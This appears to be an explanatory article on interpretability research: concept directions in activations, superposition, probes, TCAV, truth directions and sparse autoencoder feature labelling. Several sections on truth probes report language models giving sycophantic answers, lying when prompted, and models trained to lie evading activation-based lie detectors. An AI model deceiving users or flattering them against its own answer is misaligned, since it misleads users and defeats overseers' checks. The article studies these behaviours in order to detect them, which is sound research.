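# Matching directions inside neural networks to human concepts, and how far the labels can be trusted

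## What does it mean for a direction in a network to stand for a concept?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds. Training sets the numbers in these calculations automatically, and nobody decides in advance what the intermediate results should mean. Interpretability research tries to work out their meaning. One of its main methods treats the intermediate results as points in a space, picks out a direction and labels it with a concept, such as "French text", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Researchers choose the label by guessing, testing the guess and revising it. What a label means depends on what the researcher intended by it, and stating that precisely takes a little geometry.

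### Activations and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear map to the current vector, meaning that it forms weighted sums of the entries. It then computes a result from these sums and adds it to the vector. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more linear map turns it into a score for every token that might come next.

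An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one position in the input. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, usually scaled to length one. The dot product of the two, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the activation extends along the direction. For the activation (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. Dividing this by the activation's length, √5 or about 2.24, gives about 0.89, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Doubling the activation to (4, 2, 0) doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine, which measures only how closely the vectors align.

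### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning became popular through word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors that a network had learned for each word while being trained to predict the next word. Starting from the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen". They also wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?" They answered each question with the same arithmetic, choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Almost 40% of the answers were right, while random guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right.

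The test made the vectors look somewhat more regular than they are. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) explain in *Analogies minus analogy test* that the usual procedure bars the three input words from being the answer, and that without this rule the top answer is most often the word the arithmetic started from. Part of the score also comes from related words, such as "France" and "Paris", already having similar vectors. They therefore compared the steps between true pairs (France to Paris, China to Beijing) with the steps between shuffled pairs (France to Beijing, China to Paris). For several popular sets of word vectors, the true steps were more nearly parallel, so the regularity is real, though weaker than the famous example suggests.

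Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general idea its current form, the linear representation hypothesis: networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. In symbols,

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction belonging to one concept and each x is the strength of that concept in the input. Working out the strengths may take many layers and be anything but linear. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, is a weighted sum. There is a reason to expect this format. Linear maps make up most of a network's computation, and a linear map consists of dot products, so the next layer can pick up a concept stored along a direction in a single step.

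Authors differ on how much the hypothesis claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses has its own direction, from a weak one, in which only some do. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a concept without its own direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues would rather have researchers make the claim about one concept at a time, and specify the model, the place in it, and the set of inputs.

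Nanda and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations) on a model that had learned Othello, a board game with black and white discs, from records of games. Linear probes for "black" and "white" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, were right 99% of the time. The board and the network were the same in both cases, but the researchers had started with the wrong pair of labels.

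Even if every activation is a sum of concept directions, a different set of directions might produce the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) partly resolves this ambiguity. It assumes that each input involves only a few concepts and that concepts appear in sufficiently varied combinations. Under those assumptions, any other efficient set, meaning one that no alternative beats on both total size and number of directions used per input, must use at least twice as many directions as the original on at least one input. This gives an objective reason to prefer the original set. Whether concepts in real text appear in such varied combinations is an empirical question.

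### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular concept directions, and a model of general text surely needs more. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes false readings, called interference. Suppose one concept lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). An input with the first concept at strength 2 and none of the second has the activation (2, 0), yet its dot product with the second direction is 1.2. Interference can be tiny in a large space, since two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.01.

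Elhage, Hume and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training very small networks to compress five invented properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the other three. When they were rare, the networks stored more than two, on overlapping directions. Rarity helps because properties that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other, and a threshold can remove the small false readings that remain.

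*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed to store m concepts when at most k are present in any one input. If every concept must be readable by a dot product with error below ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. This works because directions can be chosen whose overlaps all stay below ε/k, so k concepts together add at most ε of interference. Since the requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of concepts a layer can hold for a given k grows exponentially with its size. The requirement grows much faster with k, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that the square is almost unavoidable. If concepts can be read by non-linear methods, only about k log(m/k) dimensions are needed. These results prove that networks can store many more concepts than they have dimensions, but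 how well superposition describes large trained models is still disputed.

A neuron is one entry of the activation, and its direction is one axis of the space. In the three-number example, the first neuron's direction is (1, 0, 0), and the activation (2, 1, 0) extends 2 along it. Axes differ from other directions only where the architecture treats each entry separately, for instance where a layer applies a threshold to each one. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in every entry.

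Even where the axes are special, concepts often lie off them. A neuron is then polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, found a neuron in the image classifier Inception V3 that responded strongly to both apples and sports fields. They took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped them by distance in activation space, and averaged the activations in each group to get a direction. One direction picked out apples and the other sports fields. But a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. If two perpendicular concept directions lie in a plane at 45 degrees to its two neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons.

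### Reading a concept and writing it

Interference also means that the direction that best detects a concept need not be the one along which the network writes it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 1 and happy at strength 2 then has the activation (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Its dot product with the cat direction is 2.2 instead of 1, because happy contributes 1.2. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0, the correct value, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. More generally, a good direction for detecting a concept leans away from the directions of other concepts likely to be present in the activation.

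Neuroscientists have had the same problem interpreting brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Anyone who read these weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that it occurs at both sensors. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, because this cancels noise and raises the correlation with the true answer from 0.83 to 0.92.

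The difference matters most in steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) in the example above would raise cat by about 1.56 but also lower happy by about 0.94. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that in earlier work on truthfulness, directions from probes steered a model significantly worse than directions from simple differences between activations. This would make sense if probes find reading directions, though other causes are possible. For image networks, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas) presents a method that learns a writing and a reading direction for each concept. On synthetic data, the method recovered the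 true pairs.

Two directions that lie close together need not stand for related concepts. Accurate reading requires each concept's writing direction to be nearly perpendicular to the *reading* directions of the others, but Garg and colleagues show that the writing directions of different concepts may still be strongly correlated with each other.

### Three things a label may mean

Someone who labels a direction "deception" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the direction is active when deception is present. The second is that the activation along the direction can be used to distinguish deceptive inputs from honest ones. The third is that the network's later computation uses the direction as a representation of deception when producing its output.

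Suppose a small network plays a bluffing card game and announces a card on each of 100 turns, 50 times truthfully and 50 times falsely. Its activations contain three directions that a hurried researcher might call "deception".

| Direction | Reading on the 50 bluffs | Reading on the 50 honest turns | Effect of removing it | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing | 3 on all | 3 on all | None | Activity only |
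| Sincerity | 0 on all | 3 on all | None | Decodability only |
| Opening bluff | 3 on two, 0 on the rest | 0 on all | Those two bluffs become truthful | Use only |

The announcing direction is active during every bluff, which could mislead a researcher who looked only at bluffs, because its activity doesn't distinguish them from honest turns. The sincerity direction sorts all 100 turns correctly, but it is inactive exactly when the network bluffs, and no later layer uses it. The opening-bluff direction does cause false announcements, but only two of the 50. The other 48 are produced another way, and a detector built on this direction would sort just 52 of the 100 turns correctly, so "bluffing on the opening move" would be a better label for it.

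Much of the literature conflates these claims. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe can establish that a representation has formed, but to show that the model uses it, researchers must change the activation and see whether the output changes as the concept implies. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that correlations are easy to find because any model that predicts text well must contain internal quantities that track things in the world. Finding one that tracks a given concept is therefore weak evidence about what the model does with it.

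Templeton and colleagues' main example, a Golden Gate Bridge direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, passes all three tests. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of learned directions. The direction was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. This is good evidence that later layers connect the direction with the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

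Even when a direction has a clear effect, more than one label may fit it. Nguyen and Leng point out that the step from "king" to "queen" fits at least three labels: male to female, words in k to words in q, and one playing card to the next one down. That pair alone can't show which label is right, but each label predicts something different about other words. If the direction means gender, it should also lead from "uncle" to "aunt"; if it means initial letters, from "kit" to "quit"; if it means rank in the deck, from "queen" to "jack". If the label "deception" is right, the direction should give a high reading on a lie about a subject missing from the original examples and a low reading on an honest essay about fraud, and removing it should lead the model to make fewer false statements. If any of these predictions fails, that is a reason to change the label.

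## How do researchers find the direction for a concept they can already name?

To find the direction for a concept they can already name, researchers can collect a contrast set, which consists of texts that contain the concept and texts that don't. They run the network on all the texts and record the activation at one layer and one position in each. Then they look for a direction along which the activations from the two groups differ. Most problems with this method come from the contrast set.

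### Difference of means and linear probes

The simplest calculation subtracts the average activation of the texts without the concept from the average of the texts with it:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose the concept is "apology" and the activations have only two entries. Texts with an apology average (5, 3) and texts without one average (2, 1), so the direction is the difference, (3, 2). But the texts with apologies may also have been longer. When the researchers collect new examples matched for length, the averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2). The difference is now (3, 0), so the second entry had tracked length. A long text with no apology might have the activation (2, 5). Its dot product with (3, 2) is 16, above the halfway point of 14.5 between the two original groups, so it would wrongly count as an apology. Its dot product with (3, 0) is 6, below the new halfway point of 10.5, so it would not.

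If activations are weighted sums of concept directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, it is easy to see what matching achieves. The difference of means is then

v = (difference in average x₁) W₁ + (difference in average x₂) W₂ + …

The direction leaves out concepts that are equally strong on average in both groups, but it includes any whose average strength differs, whether or not the researcher thought of them. Researchers call a contrast set confounded when another property varies along with the intended one.

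The other standard method is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common form:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is an activation, μ is the average of all the training activations, and p is the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the vector w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and the final w is the direction. Unlike the difference of means, a probe accounts for how activations vary within each group, so it tends to find a good direction for reading a concept. The difference of means comes closer to the writing direction, provided that the contrast set is balanced.

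Some concepts, such as fantasy stories, have no obvious opposite to put in the second group. Averaging the activations for fantasy stories alone works badly, because a language model's activations all share a large offset. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average activation over a sample of general training text from the fantasy average. They checked which vocabulary items had the highest dot products with the result. For fantasy, the list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Without the subtraction, the top five words for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories were all "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful".

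### Choices made by trial and error

Researchers must also choose which layer to use, which token to read, and which examples to collect, and they mostly do this by trying several options. Poulis and colleagues found that no single layer was best for all their tasks. A model's activations separated true from false statements about cities in early to middle layers, but did so for arithmetic only in much later layers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared three ways of calculating a direction and three ways of handling tokens, at every fifth layer of a model with 70 billion parameters. They chose logistic regression, the average over tokens, and layer 33.

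Trying many ways of building a probe inflates the best score. If the activations contained no trace of a concept and a researcher tested each probe on 100 examples, a typical probe would get 50% right, with a standard error of 5 points. The best of ten independent probes would get about 58%, and the best of 288 (from 32 layers, three token positions and three methods) would get about 64%. Real probes resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but still present. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the probe on one set of examples and reporting its score on another. Ying and colleagues chose their settings by how well probes transferred between five kinds of truth, so their scores on those five are probably a little too high. Their results on other kinds of lying don't have this problem, because they played no part in the choice.

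Balancing the examples cannot always separate two concepts, because the network itself may store them along similar directions. For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms, in which both valid and invalid arguments could have conclusions that were true or false in the real world. In two models, the difference-of-means directions for "valid" and "plausible" had an average cosine between 0.53 and 0.64. Directions for two control concepts had cosines with "valid" between −0.17 and 0.17.

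Some of this overlap could have come from sorting the syllogisms by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, because the models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was plausible. One model, answering directly, accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 2% of those with implausible ones. Its "valid" group therefore contained too many plausible conclusions. However, when the models reasoned step by step first, this bias nearly disappeared from their answers and the cosine still stayed above 0.5, so most of the overlap seems to come from the models themselves rather than the sorting.

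### Did the probe learn the concept by itself?

A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the network never represented the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, an older language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

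| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the large one could have done nearly as well on meaningless labels. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may simply be because the word is easier to recognise there.

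The random tags are not a perfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. A probe with low selectivity can memorise, but it may not have relied on memorisation to find the parts of speech.

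A probe that learns only a single direction can still memorise a lot of its training data, because activations have so many entries. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on 1,116 sentences about cities, using activations with 4,096 entries. When there are fewer sentences than entries, some direction will usually sort the training sentences perfectly even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new sentences is informative.

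Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position can't help tell them apart. The paper measures probe quality by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every such pair is ranked in the wrong order. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a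 higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

Control tasks detect memorisation but not confounding, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In the apology example, a probe that read only the length of the text would score much higher on the real labels than on random ones, because the activations encode length and length correlates with apologies in that contrast set.

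### Concept activation vectors

Neither accuracy nor selectivity shows whether the concept matters to the network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to measure this, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors or TCAV. To ask whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras, they collect photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For each photograph x of a zebra, they then calculate the sensitivity

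S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation, h is the rest of the network's calculation of the "zebra" score, and ∇h lists how fast that score changes as each entry of the activation increases. If ∇h is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. It is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity. It ignores the size of the effect, so a class in which stripes barely matter can score as high as one in which they are decisive.

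Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a different random batch, and keep the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and this test ruled it out. But with 500 runs, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. An average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would pass, since the standard error is about 0.0045. All the runs also use the same concept photographs, so repeating the training doesn't remove a confound in them. When Kim and colleagues used a direction for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, apparently because the direction had picked up suits or ties.

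They also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions to find out whether each one relied on the picture or the words. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but the networks differed on cucumbers. The TCAV scores matched these results. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, they identified the more important factor only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TCAV therefore partly tests whether a network uses a concept, but only for tiny changes to the activation. Researchers test larger changes by steering.

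### Categories and hierarchies

A yes/no contrast works for "apology" but not for "kind of animal". If a researcher averages the activations for mammals, birds and fish, the three averages form a triangle. A single direction would put them on a line, with one between the other two, although none of these animals is halfway between the others. Researchers usually use a probe with a separate weight vector for each class instead, like Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes.

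Classes also contain other classes, and Park and colleagues have proposed a geometry for this. Their earlier theory, which Nguyen and Leng summarise, covered only two-way concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, such as male and female or English and French. That theory replaces the ordinary dot product of a and b with a · C⁻¹b, where C describes how the vectors for the model's vocabulary vary. This is meant to make concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park and colleagues gave each category its own vector. In this scheme, the vector for a broad category is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower category within it.

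For example, suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0), "bird" is (2, −0.5, 0.87) and "fish" is (2, −0.5, −0.87). The steps from "animal" to the three narrower categories all have 0 as their first entry, so they are perpendicular to "animal", and their endpoints form an equilateral triangle. Replacing a mammal with a bird changes only the last two entries, since both are animals. Researchers therefore can't find the direction for "animal" from a contrast set of mammals against birds, because the first entry cancels when they subtract.

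Perpendicular vectors alone are weak evidence for such a structure, since unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. A convincing test has to compare the real hierarchy with a scrambled one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also requires each concept to be a single token, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The paper instead proposes learning a linear map from the narrower concept's activation at an early layer to the broader concept's activation at a later one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces such geometry to which words appear together in text.

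### A long test case: truth

Researchers have tested these methods hardest on truth, partly because a reliable truth direction might reveal when a model is lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. They tested each network on a topic left out of its training, and accuracy was generally good.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on the model LLaMA 30B, keeping the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. These probes sorted scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy. When they put "not" into the statements, accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that coincides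 with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". Other candidates include "commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Better data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, the quantity to minimise is

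(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. The probes met both conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. At two of the three layers they detected the word "not", giving almost every plain statement a probability near 1 and almost every negated one a probability near 0. The problem isn't limited to negation. For any property P, the probability that a statement is "true and P" and the probability that it isn't also sum to 1, so consistency can't single out truth.

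Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements and largely repaired it. They model each activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements but from true to false in negated ones.

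If t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and we ignore μ, true plain statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so the difference of means is (2, 4). A true negated statement lies at (1, −2), and its dot product with (2, 4) is −6, while a false one gets +6. The probe gets every negated statement wrong, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%. As with matching texts for length, the fix is to balance the contrast set. If it contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the t_P parts cancel, the difference of means is (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four groups correctly.

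Bürger and colleagues' method, trained on balanced data, reached 94% accuracy on topics left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well on the same data, so that accuracy was due to the balancing. Their method had a clearer advantage on text less like the training data. It correctly classified 75% of statements joined by "and" or "or", compared with 70% for logistic regression. On 104 role-play replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand into lies and truthful answers, it was right about 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

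The method also works on a newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a direction found this way in Qwen3-32B separated both plain and negated statements perfectly. In 15 versions of the model with further training, its median AUROC on new statements was 0.96. A high AUROC can still leave many errors. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the median detection rate was only 50%.

It is less clear how widely such directions apply. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, but it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, and guessing would score 0.5. Poulis and colleagues found that success on negated statements also depends heavily on the layer. In a model with 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in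 layers 4 to 10, but did well on them in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, and t_G accounted for more in later layers. The pair of directions seems to be a stage in the model's processing, not its final representation of truth.

Probes were less reliable on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer. A probe trained on the same kind of sentence with only two cities reached 0.57. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the direction, often making it almost perpendicular to the original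 one.

Angles between probes can mislead, however. Ying and colleagues recommend weighting them by how much the activations actually vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = a·Σb / (√(a·Σa) √(b·Σb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if the activations have variance 1 in the first entry, only 0.01 in the second, and no correlation between them, the weighted cosine is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83. The probes then give similar readings even though they point in nearly opposite directions. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine 56%. The 98% is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data.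 But since the ordinary cosine is a poorer guide to transfer, Poulis and colleagues' near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than their direct tests, in which probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers when it was included.

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one of them worked well on the others. The probes failed almost entirely (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. They failed equally on a set where the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. This second failure is partly due to how the set defines a lie, because a direction for factual truth should not match those labels.

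A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. The result shows that truth can be read from one direction, but the network need not have a single representation of it. If a network stored factual truth along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) could sort both sets without the network combining them. Their steering results fit this possibility, because adding the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while adding the general one made it slightly less so. The easy transfer between the five basic kinds is better evidence of something shared, but "correctness of a simple statement" would be a safer label for it than "truth".

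Deliberate lies are even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models that had been told or tempted to lie by their prompts, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations did much worse on 13 models trained to lie, whose real beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. Only a judge that read this reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to establish what the models believed.

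## How does a direction found without labels get a name?

Contrast sets can only find concepts that a researcher has already thought of. Researchers can instead learn a large set of directions from the activations alone, then work out what each one means. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produced the Golden Gate Bridge direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* hypothesizes that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, and presents the SAE as a way to find the concept directions behind them.

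### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate copy of the activation, ĥ. In the notation that Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use in *SAEVerbalizer*,

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are learned tables of weights and the b's are learned offsets. In the simplest version, f replaces negative values with zero. The list z is much longer than h. One widely used SAE for the small language model Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features for activations with 2,304 entries. Each feature's row in W_enc is its reading direction, and its column in W_dec is its writing direction.

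Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of activations to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each writing direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

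Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two rebuild the activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third rebuilds it exactly alone with strength 5, so its penalty is smaller. If activations like this are common, training will tend to produce the third direction. This helps if the direction stands for one concept, but training would also merge two separate concepts that nearly always occurred together in those proportions. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for the third direction is 4.9 instead of 5, because the shortfall adds 0.01 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.02.

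This calculation does not involve words or meanings. The features of an ordinary SAE are numbered arbitrarily, and shuffling the numbers would not change how well the SAE works. At this point, a researcher knows only feature 7's two directions and how strongly it activates on any given text.

### Guess, test, revise

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the feature's strength at every token, and collect the passages where it is highest, called top-activating examples. They then guess what these passages have in common. Such a guess is easy to make and often too broad, because many descriptions fit the same few passages.

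Parkhamchuk and Payne give an example from the Gemma-2-2B SAE, using activations from 30 million tokens of text. "Video" was a plausible first label for one feature. If that label was right, sentences about music videos should have activated the feature, but test sentences of that kind did not. The label that remained after testing was "recorded evidence".

The most useful test sentences are those on which the competing labels disagree, as in this invented set:

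| Test sentence | "Video" predicts | "Recorded evidence" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The jury watched a video of the robbery. | Active | Active |
| The band released a video for its new single. | Active | Inactive |
| The jury heard a recording of the phone call. | Inactive | Active |

Even a strong response to the first sentence wouldn't show which of the two labels fits better. Sentences like the second ruled out the label "video". The third would test the new label, "recorded evidence". If the feature stayed inactive on it, "video evidence" would be a better label.

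Researchers also need to look beyond the strongest examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the top passages often suggest a single clear pattern, while the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier. A label that fits only the top passages may be wrong about most of the cases where the feature is active.

### Automating the loop

Nobody can label thousands or millions of features by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons. They showed it passages in which each token came with the activation of one neuron, and asked for a short label. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the label alone, and the label was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Most scores were low. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the labels captured more than half of the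 variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, or 1.7%. Results like this encouraged researchers to label SAE features instead of neurons.

The non-profit research group EleutherAI built Delphi, the standard pipeline for labelling features automatically. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes its use on SAEs of several sizes for two open models. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label. Another call to a language model then scores the label, for example by using it to predict which passages or tokens activate the feature. These scoring methods take less compute than Bills and colleagues', which matters when there are millions of features to label. In its basic form, Delphi does not revise a label after scoring it.

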